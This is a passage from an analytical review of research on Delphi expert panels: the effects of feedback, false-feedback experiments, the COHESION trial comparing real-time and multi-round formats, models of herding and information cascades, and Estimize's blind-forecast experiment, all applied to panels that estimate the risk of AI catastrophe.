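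The team also compared Delphi with discussion. Two groups of five graduate students alternated between the methods on twenty questions. The Delphi median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's agreed answer on 7, a difference that could easily be chance. In another experiment, 23 people answered, saw the median and quartiles, answered again, and then talked in groups of two or three before answering a third time. The numerical feedback improved the overall median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight. Talking seems to have added little, but these were trivia questions, and few students would have had good arguments to offer about them.

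### The pull of the median and the pull of the truth

Revision depended mostly on how far a student's first answer was from the group's median. Dalkey found that the chance of a student changing an answer rose almost in a straight line with this distance, up to about twice the distance from the median to the quartile. Students further from the median also made larger changes. More of them than expected moved exactly to the nearest quartile, so they seem to have treated the quartiles as targets too.

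The distance between a student's answer and the truth had a weaker effect. Suppose the median is 100 and the true value is 200. If one student says 50 and another says 200, both are a factor of two from the median, but the student who said 50 will, on average, make the larger revision. Neither student can see the true value, so what Dalkey called the "pull of the true" must come from something they already know. One likely explanation is that people who are badly wrong often realise they are guessing and move towards the median more readily.

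A median does not necessarily improve when people move towards it. If five people answer 10, 20, 30, 60 and 100, and each moves halfway to the median, their new answers are 20, 25, 30, 45 and 65, and the median is still 30. It can change only if somebody crosses it or the person in the middle moves.

Dalkey explained the improvement by comparing "holdouts", who kept their first answers, with "swingers", who changed them. The holdouts' first answers were more accurate. If the true value is 100, the holdouts average 100 and an equal number of swingers average 200, the group's average is 150. If the swingers then move halfway towards the group's average, they average 175, and the group's average falls to 137.5. It improves because only the less accurate half changed their answers. If the true value had been 200, the same revision would have made the average less accurate.

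Even this does not explain the whole gain. The full group's average was more accurate than the holdouts' on 94 questions before feedback and on 125 afterwards. The swingers could not have produced this change simply by moving towards the group's average. Some of them apparently used knowledge they had not used the first time, and Dalkey could not say how the second round had led them to use it.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola found a similar link between accuracy and stubbornness nearly fifty years later, but a larger experiment then showed that groups can't rely on it. Dalkey's results suggest another reason to be cautious about relying on it when estimating the risk of AI catastrophe. The holdouts in his groups tended to be people whose first answers were close to the median. When the median is roughly right, those people are both accurate and under little pressure to move. But suppose an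 AI panel has a median of 5% and the true risk is 0.1%. A member who says 0.1% is at a fiftieth of the median and will be under some of the strongest pressure in the group to move. That member may still hold out, but it will be harder than for the less accurate members near the median.

Dalkey also found that when a group's first answer was already very accurate, revision tended to make it worse. He suggested identifying such questions in advance and skipping the second round for them. That would require a reliable way to tell which first answers are accurate, and nobody has one for estimates of AI catastrophe risk.

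### Showing a panel results that are not its own

Panellists who are shown the real median may move towards it because it is a good estimate, or because they would have done so anyway after reconsidering. False feedback removes much of this uncertainty, because the experimenter can show them a number they had no other reason to move towards.

Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer gave participants false feedback in an experiment they describe in Linstone and Turoff's collection. Members of a class rated the importance of nine goals for an imaginary transport project on a nine-point scale. After each round they received a histogram and the mean of the ratings for each goal. The feedback after the first round was accurate for eight of the goals. For the other one, keeping construction and operating costs low, the experimenters gave them a false histogram with a much lower mean than the real one. They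 chose this goal because the class had seemed to agree on it, and they expected the false feedback to surprise most people.

A number of participants lowered their ratings towards the false mean, rather than ignoring it or raising their ratings in protest to pull the group back up. After participants saw the real results of the second round, the third-round ratings were close to their starting level, though slightly lower. The experimenters' explanation is that people wanted to be near what they took to be the consensus, and felt able to return to their original view once the group seemed to be moving back towards it.

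The experimenters thought the slight drop was a lasting effect of the false feedback. This is doubtful, because the goal's mean rating fell by 0.28 points, from 6.14 in the first round to 5.86 in the fourth, and four of the other eight goals moved at least as far with accurate feedback throughout. The temporary shift in the second round is better evidence that the false feedback had an effect, but it comes from one goal in one class, with no comparison group that saw the true histogram.

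Other researchers found that answers moved in the same direction. Cyphert and Gant published an experiment with false feedback in education research in 1971, and in 1978 OBrien cited three such studies. In all three, the mean answer moved towards the invented result in the second round. OBrien concluded that an organiser can use a Delphi to guide opinion as well as collect it.

These panels were anonymous, so members were not deferring to a famous colleague or avoiding a quarrel with the head of department, but they were still exposed to the displayed number. Anonymity may also reduce pressure from particular people less than organisers suppose. OBrien found 19 studies that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, and 13 of them reported no difference in the answers. However, those questionnaires did not show people each other's answers, so the comparison is weak evidence about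 a panel of well-known experts who might have to defend an unpopular number in public.

We can't tell from the false-feedback experiments whether participants were herding or anchoring, because they believed the invented number came from the group. To find out, the experimenters would have needed other participants who saw the same number and knew it was random.

The experiments do show that convergence is poor evidence that members have pooled what they know. Members of an honestly run panel can also converge on a misleading number. If the organiser happens to recruit unusually pessimistic experts, the first median will be too high, and showing it will draw the less pessimistic members towards it. Although the organiser reports this median truthfully, it will affect members much as an invented one would.

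### Did the panel agree, or did the procedure make it agree?

The harshest criticism of Delphi came from RAND itself. For *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the usual practice with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He complained of vague questions, snap judgements on complex issues and arbitrary choices of expert, and described the result as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He wanted governments and companies to stop using conventional Delphi until researchers had shown by experiment that it worked.

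Helmer called this a "singularly vituperative attack", as OBrien recounts, and a journal devoted an issue to replies. Sackman overreached in places. He had not surveyed all the applications, and wrote that the unreliability of most Delphi results was "suggested, but not proven". A badly worded questionnaire is a fault in a particular study and would spoil a survey without feedback just as easily. But his complaint about consensus fits the false-feedback experiments well.

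Fred Woudenberg made a similar case in a 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*. He found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods of judgement, and argued that panels reach consensus mainly because the statistics they are shown put pressure on members to conform.

In the same year, Gene Rowe, George Wright and Fergus Bolger defended the idea behind Delphi while criticising much of the research on it. They pointed out that many laboratory Delphis differed substantially from the original design, so their poor results were weak evidence against Delphi itself. Their account of how a panel could improve resembles Dalkey's, with the less accurate members revising more than the accurate ones. They also thought that feedback of only a median or mean gives members too little to learn from, because it does not explain why anyone disagrees.

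Studies that compare Delphi directly with other methods have mixed results. In one study OBrien reviewed, Holland found that Delphi gave more accurate group estimates than a committee or a plain questionnaire. Miner compared three ways for groups to solve a problem that needed technical accuracy, and Delphi produced the lowest-quality solutions. OBrien concluded that the method was still unproven after 25 years.

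Critics and defenders of Delphi are partly arguing about different effects of feedback. In Dalkey's experiments, seeing the median produced most of the convergence, as Woudenberg would expect, and the group's answer also became slightly more accurate, as Rowe, Wright and Bolger would expect. In a panel on AI catastrophe, the organiser can see the agreement, which the critics are right to distrust, but not whether accuracy improved.

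### Numbers, reasons and facts

A bare median may pull people's answers without teaching them anything, so Dalkey's team tested whether adding written reasons would help. In one group, students whose second answers lay outside the first-round quartiles had to explain them, and everyone in the group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group saw only the numbers. The group that saw reasons was no more accurate than the control group and did not improve more. In another experiment that circulated reasons, accuracy peaked in the second round and then declined, but there was no control group, so it is unclear whether the reasons caused the decline.

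This result is disappointing for anyone who hopes that panels learn from argument, but students guessing the number of telephones in Africa probably had few reasons worth reading. An AI researcher may know about an experiment or a flaw in an argument that others on the panel have missed. Sharing reasons can therefore help a panel on AI risk more, but it can also let a persuasive expert who is mistaken mislead the others more.

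Dalkey also wondered whether the median caused the problem by giving members a clear target. He proposed telling them only where they stood in the distribution, for instance that 80% of the group had given a lower answer, so that they would know they were unusual without having a particular number to move to. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970) tried this in *The Delphi Method, IV*, and it worked no better than showing the median and quartiles.

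Their second variation was more successful. They gave members the median and quartiles as before, but added a fact relevant to the question, so members learned more than what the rest of the panel thought. For the question about telephones, this might be the population of Africa. The answers became significantly more accurate, and people changed more of them.

An organiser could do something similar for AI risk, perhaps by circulating the results of a recent safety test between rounds. But the organiser would have to choose which facts to share, and experts who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about which evidence matters. A selection that one camp considers helpful background may look to another like a hint about the desired answer. Asking members of each camp to nominate evidence would reduce this problem but lengthen the questionnaire.

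### Why people say they changed their answers

Medical researchers have asked Delphi members why they revised. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied three surveys run to agree on which outcomes clinical trials for anal, stomach and prostate cancer should measure. Patients and health professionals rated the importance of possible outcomes from 1 to 9, saw how others had rated them, and rated them again. In all, 967 people completed both rounds, and 84% to 97% of them, depending on the survey, changed at least one score.

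The members gave 2,298 reasons for their changes, of which the researchers could classify 2,068. The most common, at 23%, was having had time to reflect. Another 21% involved "vicarious thinking", or trying to see the question from someone else's position. About two thirds of these, or only 14% of all the classified reasons, explicitly mentioned other people's scores. Many of the other reasons concerned the outcome itself, such as how badly it would affect a patient's life.

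The displayed scores may well have influenced more than 14% of the changes. People are not always aware of what influenced them, and it is more flattering to say they thought again than to say they copied others. Many also gave no explanation. In the stomach cancer survey, the researchers asked for a reason only when a score crossed a threshold of importance, and 191 of the 494 people this happened to (39%) gave at least one.

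Some of that influence was sensible. Health professionals mentioned other people's perspectives more often than patients did, and 103 of the 291 reasons that cited others' scores referred specifically to patients' scores. A surgeon might learn, for example, that patients care more than expected about a side effect, which is relevant information. This was possible because the feedback showed the scores of patients and professionals separately. A single median for the whole panel would have hidden any difference between them. An AI panel could likewise separate the answers of machine-learning researchers from those of professional forecasters, though it is less clear which group should defer to the other.

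Time to reflect accounted for 16% of the reasons in the anal cancer survey, 25% in the stomach cancer survey and 38% in the prostate cancer survey, which had gaps between rounds of four, eight and nineteen weeks respectively. Fish and colleagues rightly say that this is not enough to establish a connection between the length of the gap and the share, since the surveys also differed in other ways. But the possibility matters for AI, where a lot can happen in nineteen weeks. If a striking new model appears between rounds and everyone's estimate rises, the organiser might mistake a common reaction to the news for the effect of feedback.

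Everybody in these surveys saw the others' scores, so Fish and colleagues could not measure how much people would have revised without them. The reasons people gave about reflection suggest that some would have revised anyway. In the Zurich experiment, however, students who answered five times without feedback hardly converged. Reconsidering alone seems to move people's answers in different directions, while seeing the same number brings them closer together. To separate the two effects on an AI panel, an organiser could randomly choose some members to answer the second round without seeing a summary, then compare their revisions with everyone else's.

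## The randomised trial of real-time Delphi against rounds

In a classic Delphi, members can wait weeks for the summary of a round, and some have left by the time it arrives. Real-time Delphi removes the wait, but what members see depends on when they log in. A randomised trial compared this format with ordinary rounds and found mostly small differences. However, its organisers hid the group's ratings from each member until that member had entered their own, which many real-time surveys don't do.

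### How the software works

Theodore Gordon, who had helped to popularise Delphi in the 1960s, and the software developer Adam Pease published the real-time version in 2006. DARPA, the American military research agency, funded the work because it wanted expert judgements quickly in tactical situations. Gordon (2007), in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study*, then used the method in a global energy study and judged the information to be as rich as the slower method with rounds would have produced. He was assessing a method he had helped to invent, and rich information is not necessarily accurate.

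On a typical platform, an expert opens a question about the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, enters 2% and saves it. The screen then shows the median so far (5%), the range of the middle half of the answers (1% to 15%) and the reasons other members have given. The expert can change the 2%, add a reason or move on. If the middle half runs from 3% to 20% when the expert logs in again two weeks later, many platforms will flag the 2% as unusual, although the expert hasn't changed it. On the closing date, the organiser takes everyone's answers as they stand, including those of people who never came back.

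Kloker, Straub and colleagues (2018) reviewed the published real-time Delphi platforms in *The Effect of Social Reputation on Retention* and found no standard definition of the method. Some organisers had everyone log in together for "hot periods" of an hour or two so that members could react to each other immediately. Another organiser left out the group's answers because the aim was to find disagreement.

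Current software lets the organiser make most of these choices. Steiner helped to develop one such platform, Durvey, and describes it in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*. Organisers can decide when members see results, when they may revise their answers and whether they can read each other's comments. They can also let members "like" comments, which makes popular arguments easier to find but gives early opinions another way to influence later ones.

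Organisers have already used the format for questions about AI. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports a survey on how to govern AI systems that could match or exceed humans at solving new problems. Between mid-November and the end of December 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them answered at least one question. They could return as often as they liked to read other people's comments and edit their own. They rated proposals rather than estimating the risk of catastrophe. Of five models of global governance, 51% of participants rated the most popular highly for effectiveness, and 41% rated the least popular highly. The order in which people arrived could easily affect a ranking this close if later participants were influenced by earlier ones.

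### Answering before or after seeing the group

The most important choice is whether experts must answer a question before they see the others' answers. In IZT's version, everyone can read the others' assessments from the start. PH Schwäbisch Gmünd, a German university of education, defines real-time Delphi as a survey in which experts see the group's answers after entering their own. Both versions show answers live, but only the second guarantees the organiser an estimate from everyone made before they saw the others' answers.

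Kloker and colleagues recommend hiding feedback until members have answered, so that they don't anchor on the group's number. In their review, only one cluster of researchers, at the European Business School in Germany, followed this rule. That is surprising, since the rule is easy to implement. The software only has to hide the chart until the member saves a number.

An expert who is curious about the group's answers may type 10% just to unlock the chart, and only then think about the question. Seeing the results for one question can also influence an expert's first answer to a related one. For example, an expert might answer a question about AI catastrophe by 2050, see the group's median and then answer the same question for 2100 with that median in mind. An organiser can prevent this by collecting first estimates for every question before showing any results.

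The first member to answer a real-time survey also gets no feedback, and the second sees one person's opinion presented as the group's. Several developers therefore advise organisers to gather some answers from a test panel before opening the survey. Durvey can hide the results until a set number of experts have finished. *Protocol for the development of a core outcome set for neonatal sepsis* describes a version that shows how many people have answered alongside what they said, so a member can tell a median of three answers from a median of eighty.

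### A comparison of different studies

For a decade, the main evidence that the format made no difference came from the European Business School group. In *Validating an innovative real-time Delphi approach*, Gnatzy, Warth and colleagues (2011) used data from conventional and real-time studies to check whether early answers influenced the results, whether members reacted differently to feedback, and whether the freedom to revise at any time changed how answers converged. They found no significant differences between the formats and concluded that the change of procedure had not affected the final results.

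This is weak evidence. Quirke, Healy and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set*, point out that nobody had randomly assigned the participants, and that the surveys took place in different countries and at different times. A difference in topic or membership could have hidden any extra convergence caused by real-time feedback. The result also applies only to real-time surveys that hide feedback until participants have given a first answer, as Gnatzy's group did.

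### How the COHESION trial worked

Quirke and colleagues planned a better test inside COHESION, a project on neonatal encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function in newborn babies. The project's researchers wanted to agree on a minimum set of outcomes that every trial of a treatment should measure, such as survival, seizures or later learning difficulties. They needed a Delphi survey for this anyway, so they ran two versions and randomly assigned each participant to one.

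Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023, *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*) randomised 222 people to a multi-round or real-time Delphi survey, 111 to each. The two groups had almost the same mix of parents or caregivers, health professionals and researchers. Participants rated the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9. The survey started with 87 outcomes, and the researchers added five that participants suggested, for a total of 92.

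In the real-time version, participants rated an outcome without seeing anyone else's ratings. The page then refreshed and showed bar charts of how each of the three groups had rated it. Participants could change their rating immediately or return to change it at any time while the survey was open. In the version with rounds, participants rated all the outcomes in the first round and saw the same kind of bar charts in the second and third.

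To avoid starting with empty charts, the researchers recruited 34 people early from all three groups and assigned 17 to each version. The 17 in the real-time version rated everything before the survey opened to others, and the researchers later invited them back to see the charts. According to the protocol, a few initial participants might otherwise influence the consensus, and through it everyone who came later.

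The researchers had also planned to let people explain ratings that were six or more points from the group's, but dropped this because the consensus kept changing. The trial therefore mainly tested the effect of showing people numbers, and it provides little evidence about a real-time panel on AI risk in which members read each other's arguments.

### Completion and classification

In the real-time version, 83% of participants completed the survey, compared with 54% in the three-round version. The real-time survey was also open for 14 weeks instead of 20. Both are real advantages, but the completion figures exaggerate the difference in dropout. Real-time participants counted as finished once they had reviewed the outcomes once more after seeing the charts, while three-round participants had to do so in two further rounds, weeks apart. At the end of the second round, when three-round participants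 had also seen feedback once, 65% were still taking part. Using that fairer comparison reduces the real-time version's lead from 29 percentage points to 18.

The researchers counted a consensus to include an outcome if at least 70% of participants rated it 7 to 9 and fewer than 15% rated it 1 to 3, or if more than 70% of parents rated it 7 to 9. They counted a consensus to leave it out if no more than half of each group rated it 7 to 9. All other outcomes had no consensus. According to the abstract, 26 outcomes were classified differently in the two versions, but the figure in the discussion is 25, which matches the published list of outcomes. No outcome had a consensus to include it in one version and a consensus to leave it out in the other.

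It is hard to say whether 25 out of 92 is a lot, because the researchers didn't run two copies of the same version to measure how much disagreement to expect by chance. Even if two surveys were identical, their results would differ on borderline outcomes. Suppose that 70% of all eligible people would rate an outcome 7 to 9. Random samples of 92 and 60 people, the numbers who finished each version, would typically differ by about six percentage points, enough to put one above the line and the other below it.

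Of the 25 outcomes that the two versions classified differently, 23 got a more favourable classification in the real-time version, which classified 65 outcomes as "in", against 50 for the version with rounds. If chance alone had put each outcome on one side of a threshold, the differences should have gone both ways. But the same people rated all the outcomes within each version, so a slightly more generous group of participants could have produced the whole pattern. The more generous raters may also have dropped out of the version with rounds, which took longer, or the real-time format itself may have raised the ratings. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations, and no one can say which list was better, because importance ratings have no true answer.

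### How many people changed their ratings

To compare reactions to feedback, the researchers used an equation that Gnatzy and colleagues had developed:

correction = b₀ + b₁ × distance + b₂ × format + b₃ × (distance × format)

Here the correction is the change between a person's first and final rating, the distance is how far the person was from the group's final mean, and the format is 1 for real-time and 0 for rounds. The last coefficient, b₃, measures whether people at the same distance moved by different amounts in the two formats. Its size was 0.05, and real-time participants moved less. A person three points from the mean would therefore have moved about 0.15 points less in the real-time version. Quirke and colleagues call this difference trivial and think it reached statistical significance only because there were so many ratings.

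They also conclude that the real-time version produced more convergence, which is doubtful. Among people who changed a rating, the standard deviation fell from 2.07 to 1.68. But most ratings did not change, and across the whole real-time version the standard deviation fell only from 1.92 to 1.87, which was not quite statistically significant. In the version with rounds it fell from 2.17 to 2.08, a slightly larger drop (about 4% against 3%). Comparing only the people who changed a rating in the real-time version with everyone in the other version makes the real-time format look better at producing agreement than it was. *Management of plexiform neurofibromas in neurofibromatosis type 1*, a report by an Italian medical panel, nevertheless lists better convergence among the advantages of real-time surveys.

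First ratings were already less spread out in the real-time version (1.92 against 2.17), even though participants gave them before seeing how others had rated the same outcome. This may be chance, or participants may have learned from the charts as they went along. By the fiftieth outcome, a participant had seen how others rated the previous 49 and knew roughly how generous they were. In the version with rounds, nobody saw this information until the first round was over. A real-time AI survey with several related probabilities would have the same weakness.

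From first to last, 93.3% of ratings stayed the same among the 17 early recruits, compared with 85.9% among those who joined later. Across 87 outcomes, that is an average of about six changed ratings per early recruit and twelve per later one, although a few people may have made most of the changes.

People may have kept their ratings because they were satisfied with them, as Quirke and colleagues suggest. They also had little time to reconsider, since the chart appeared moments after they answered. In the surveys that Fish and colleagues studied, the most common reason people gave for changing a score was that they'd had time to reflect. Seeing one's own answer next to the group's may also discourage changes. Meijering and Tobi (2018) randomly assigned experts in a Delphi study to see feedback with or without their own earlier ratings, and those who didn't see their own ratings changed their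 opinions more often. Members who return to The Millennium Project's current real-time platform see their own answers alongside the group's, which could make them less likely to change.

The low rate of revision limits what we can learn about herding from the trial. Everyone answered blind first and only one rating in seven changed afterwards, so feedback had little opportunity to distort the result. The trial is good evidence that showing live results after a blind answer did no dramatic harm compared with showing them between rounds. But since participants in both versions saw feedback, and only after answering, we can't tell how either version would compare with a survey without feedback or what would have happened if people had seen the charts first.

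### Did it matter when people joined?

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether later recruits followed the group more closely. They left out unchanged ratings and estimated what fraction of the distance to the group's final mean people covered when they revised. The estimate was 0.78 for the first recruit, 0.89 for the 56th and 1.01 for the last. Someone who revised a rating that was four points from the final mean would have moved an estimated 3.1 points towards it if they joined first, and about four points if they joined last.

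This looks like what critics of live visibility would predict, with later members giving in to a more established consensus. A less worrying explanation is that the calculation uses the group's final mean. Early recruits who moved all the way to the average on the screen might still have ended up some distance from the final mean, because the average later changed, while late recruits saw an average that was almost final. Early and late recruits could therefore have produced different coefficients even if they were equally willing to follow the group.

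Even a coefficient of 1 does not prove that people copied the mean. Suppose participants ignored the chart and rated the outcome again from scratch. If their new ratings were unrelated to their old ones and scattered around the group's mean, people who started four points above it would come down by four points on average, and the coefficient would be 1 although nobody copied anything. Real participants probably did pay attention to the chart, but the order effect is too ambiguous to show how much, and it describes fewer than one in seven of the ratings.

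### If members saw the running mean first

COHESION's participants answered blind, so the trial can't show what happens in surveys like IZT's, where members can read the others' answers before giving their own. A simple model gives some idea of what could happen, but nobody has measured these effects in a panel on AI catastrophe.

Suppose experts answer one at a time and never revise. The first gives a private view. Everyone after that sees the mean of the answers so far and gives it a weight w:

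answer = w × running mean + (1 − w) × private view

When k people have answered and one more does, the old mean makes up a share (k + w)/(k + 1) of the new one. The k existing answers contribute the k in the numerator, and the new answer contributes the w because it gives the old mean a weight of w. In a panel of n people, the first person's share of the final mean is therefore the product of (k + w)/(k + 1) for every k from 1 to n − 1.

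With w = 0.5, the first person's share is 75% after two answers, 62.5% after three and about 35% after ten. After twenty, it is 25%, while the last person's is 2.5%. An equal share would be 5%. The first five people together have slightly more influence than the other fifteen.

Now suppose the first expert says 50% and the other nineteen privately believe 1%. Everyone works in log-odds, including the organiser, who averages the answers in log-odds and converts the result back to a probability.

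| Weight given to the running mean | First expert's share of the final mean | Panel estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (everyone independent) | 5% | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 12% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% |
| 0.75 | 51% | 9.6% |

If the same expert answered last, the panel estimate with w = 0.5 would be 1.1%. The estimate is nearly three times as high when that expert answers earlier, even though the twenty people and the question are the same. The weight of 0.25 may be more realistic, since people gave their neighbours' average about that much weight in the experiment by Becker, Brackbill and Centola. Experts with firm views on AI may give the group even less weight.

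In this model, the problem gets worse if people give the group more weight as more of them answer. Someone who sees the mean of nine answers, and thinks all ten people are equally well informed, might give the mean nine tenths of the weight, which would be correct if the nine answers were independent. If everyone reasons this way, the first person's share of the final mean is (n + 1)/(2n), which is 52.5% in a panel of twenty and stays above half however large the panel. The panel estimate in the example rises to about 10%. Showing how many people have answered, as in the protocol on neonatal sepsis, could encourage members to reason this way.

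The first expert has much less influence if the experts see the running median instead of the mean. In the example, if they move halfway towards the median in log-odds, the organiser reports a final median of 1.6%, which is still higher than the 1% that nineteen of the twenty believe.

A visible average won't necessarily push a panel's estimate upwards. If the first person to answer is as likely to be too low as too high, the errors will balance out over many panels, but each panel will be less reliable. In the model with w = 0.5, twenty experts with independent private views give a final mean that is only as precise as the average of about ten independent views. Simoiu and colleagues' experiment fits this reasonably well, since showing the running median did little harm on average but crowds that started badly did not recover. On an AI panel, however, the order in which experts answer may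 not be random. Those who worry about catastrophe every day might well open a survey about it sooner than colleagues who think the subject is silly.

The model omits some things that would reduce the problem. Early members can return and revise their answers, although the early recruits in COHESION seldom did. Members may also learn from each other's reasons, which would improve their private views.

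Recruiting some people early, as COHESION did, makes the panel less dependent on any one person. If five of the twenty experts answer blind before the others see anything, and one of them says 50%, that person's share of the final mean is 10% and the panel estimate is 1.6%, down from 3.1%. But the five together still have just over half the influence, the same as the first five would have had without this precaution. If the organiser recruits them all from one camp, the panel estimate will lean towards that camp's view. For example, if all five say 20% and the other fifteen privately believe 1%, the panel estimate is 4.9%, compared with 2.2% if all twenty answer independently.

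If every member gives a first estimate before seeing anyone else's, the order in which they answer no longer affects the result. The organiser can average these twenty estimates, weighting each at 5%, and get 1.3% in the original example whatever the members do after the chart appears.

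## The Estimize experiment in hiding other forecasters' numbers

Unlike COHESION's importance ratings, company earnings have a true value, which the company announces every quarter. In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, Da and Huang (2019) studied Estimize, a website where anyone can forecast those earnings. They compared forecasts by people who had seen other users' numbers with forecasts by people who hadn't. Seeing the numbers made individuals more accurate but the group's average less accurate. People can learn sensibly from each other and still reach a poor collective answer, and information cascades are an extreme example of this.

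### How often an information cascade goes wrong

In the earlier example of a cascade, experts answered yes or no in turn, and each had private evidence that was right two times in three. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) modelled such cascades in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, where anyone torn between the two answers tosses a coin. With that rule, we can calculate how often a crowd goes wrong if yes and no are equally likely to be right at the start.

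If the right answer is yes, the first person says yes with probability 2/3. The second person gives the same answer as the first if their own evidence supports it. If it doesn't, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second person tosses a coin.

| First two answers | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 2/3 × 5/6 = 5/9 | Everyone else says yes |
| Both no | 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9 | Everyone else says no |
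| One of each | 2/9 | The third person starts afresh |

After two people say yes, the odds that yes is right are 2.5 to 1. If a third person has evidence for no, that halves the odds to 1.25 to 1. That person is only 56% sure of yes but still says it, and so does everyone after them.

If the first two people disagree, the process starts again with the next two. The crowd is therefore 2.5 times as likely to settle on the right answer as on the wrong one, so it is wrong 2/7 of the time, or 29%. That is barely better than one person answering alone, who would be wrong 33% of the time. The chance that the crowd still hasn't settled after ten people is about 0.05%, and once it has settled on a wrong answer, adding a thousand more people won't correct it. If 101 people answered separately, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand tries.

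The figure of 2/7 holds only if people who are torn toss a coin. If they follow their own evidence instead, the second person's answer always shows what that person knows, and the crowd goes wrong one time in five.

A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. In their later review, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that even a modest piece of public news can overturn one. A panel that looks unanimous could therefore change its mind suddenly, which would surprise an organiser who had taken the unanimity for strong evidence.

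Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no can prevent a strict cascade, but people round their answers, and questionnaires may offer only coarse options. If the lowest option in a survey on AI catastrophe is "below 1%", an expert whose evidence moves them from 0.01% to 0.5% will tick the same box as before, and nobody else will learn about that evidence from the survey.

### Reputations and prizes

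People in a cascade follow others because they want to be right, but people may also follow others to look competent. A fund manager may be fired for losing money on an investment that no one else made, but has an excuse if everyone else made it too. Bikhchandani and colleagues distinguish their theory of cascades from a model by Scharfstein and Stein, in which managers copy earlier managers to improve their reputation for ability.

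Hiding earlier answers stops a cascade, but it may not completely prevent reputational herding, since a nervous expert can often guess what colleagues will say. Anonymity mainly helps against reputational herding.

Contests can push people away from the consensus. Suppose most forecasters expect a company to earn 50 cents a share, and one has private information that makes 52 cents the best guess. If only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, that person may do better by saying 55, which has fewer close competitors and would win if earnings turned out unusually high. Da and Huang cite several studies of this "antiherding", in which people exaggerate their private information to stand out. The exaggeration creates disagreement that makes a panel look more independent than it is.

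Estimize users earned points for beating the Wall Street consensus, the average forecast of professional analysts. The points rose steeply for bold forecasts that proved correct, but so did the penalties for bold forecasts that proved wrong. The site kept the exact formula secret. Da and Huang use "herding" for any weight people give to others' estimates, whatever their motive, so we cannot tell from their results how many users were learning from others and how many were protecting a reputation.

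Experts on AI risk may feel both pressures. A cautious academic might prefer a number close to the survey median, while someone promoting a book might benefit from an extreme one.

### What the website's records showed

The observational data cover 2,516 users and 2,147 quarterly earnings announcements by 730 companies between March 2012 and March 2015. About a third of the users were financial professionals, and a fifth were students. Before forecasting, users could open a page with the company's past earnings, the Wall Street consensus, the current Estimize average and every individual forecast on the site. Estimize recorded who opened the page, and Da and Huang counted a forecast as made after viewing if the user had spent more than five seconds on it. For a typical announcement, 36% of forecasts were made after viewing.

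They then estimated how much weight users gave to their own information. Let h be the weight that would make an individual's forecast most accurate, and k the weight that person actually gives. When Da and Huang compared users' errors with how far their forecasts were from the current average, the slope of the relationship gave an estimate of

1 − h/k.

The result was 0.424 for people who hadn't viewed the page and 0.150 for those who had. If h was the same for both groups, people who hadn't viewed the page gave their own information about 1.74 times the ideal weight, and those who had gave it about 1.18 times.

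So even the users who saw the others' forecasts gave, on average, slightly too much weight to their own information. Copying the crowd more would have made their individual forecasts more accurate, but the copying they already did apparently made the group's forecast less accurate. Da and Huang point out that overconfidence can help a crowd, because overconfident people keep contributing information that more modest people would discard.

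Viewing the page reduced an individual's error by about 0.7 cents per share, or 0.3 cents when Da and Huang compared forecasts by the same user. But the group's average was less accurate when more of its members had looked. They estimated that going from nobody looking to everybody looking would add 3.8 cents to the error of the group's average, a large increase given that the median error was three cents. For each announcement, they also compared the average of the forecasts made after viewing with the average of those made without viewing. The average without viewing was closer to the truth 59% of the time.

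These comparisons have a weakness, because users chose whether to look. People with little information of their own may have been more likely to open the page, and some announcements may have attracted more views because they were hard to predict. Da and Huang adjusted for several such differences, but only an experiment could account for the ones they hadn't measured.

### Hiding the page at random

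During the second and third quarters of 2015, Estimize randomly selected some stocks, and then some of the users who visited those stocks' pages. These "blind" users saw the page without the current Estimize average or anyone's individual forecast. After making a forecast, they saw the full page and could revise their number.

Everyone could still see the Wall Street consensus. The experiment therefore compared people who saw the consensus with people who saw both the consensus and the other Estimize forecasts, so it did not test complete independence.

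Da and Huang paired each blind forecast with the one made closest in time by a user who could see the full page. About 27% of the users in each group were professionals, and the two groups' past forecasts had been about equally accurate. In 103 announcements with at least 15 pairs, individual forecasts made with the full page available were about 0.2 cents more accurate. But the average of the blind forecasts was more accurate than the average of the others in 62 of the 103 announcements.

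Da and Huang report a p-value below 0.0001 for this result, which seems too small. A fair coin would land heads at least 62 times in 103 tosses about 2% of the time. That is still reasonable evidence for hiding the page, particularly alongside the observational results, but much weaker than a p-value below 0.0001 would be.

For the 13 stocks in the pilot experiment, the researchers also compared the blind forecasts with the same people's forecasts after the full page appeared. Half the blind users revised within ten minutes. Judging by the regression, revisers moved about half the distance from their own forecast to the Estimize average, considerably more than people moved in the experiments on calories and crowds. The blind average was more accurate for ten stocks and the revised average for two, with one tie.

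Ten wins to two sounds decisive, but most of the differences were tiny, as these five stocks show.

| Company | Blind users | Error of the blind average (cents) | Error of the revised average (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 133 | 7.44 | 7.45 |
| Facebook | 91 | 2.27 | 2.36 |
| Ford | 24 | 3.42 | 3.92 |
| Goldman Sachs | 17 | 166.82 | 168.12 |
| Gilead | 58 | 53.41 | 50.47 |

The blind average beat the revised average more often than it lost to it, but it lost by more on Gilead than it won by on any other stock. Over all 13 stocks, the average error was 22.9 cents both before and after revision. Da and Huang tested each result by leaving out one forecaster at a time. This shows whether a result depended on a single person, but not whether it would recur with different stocks.

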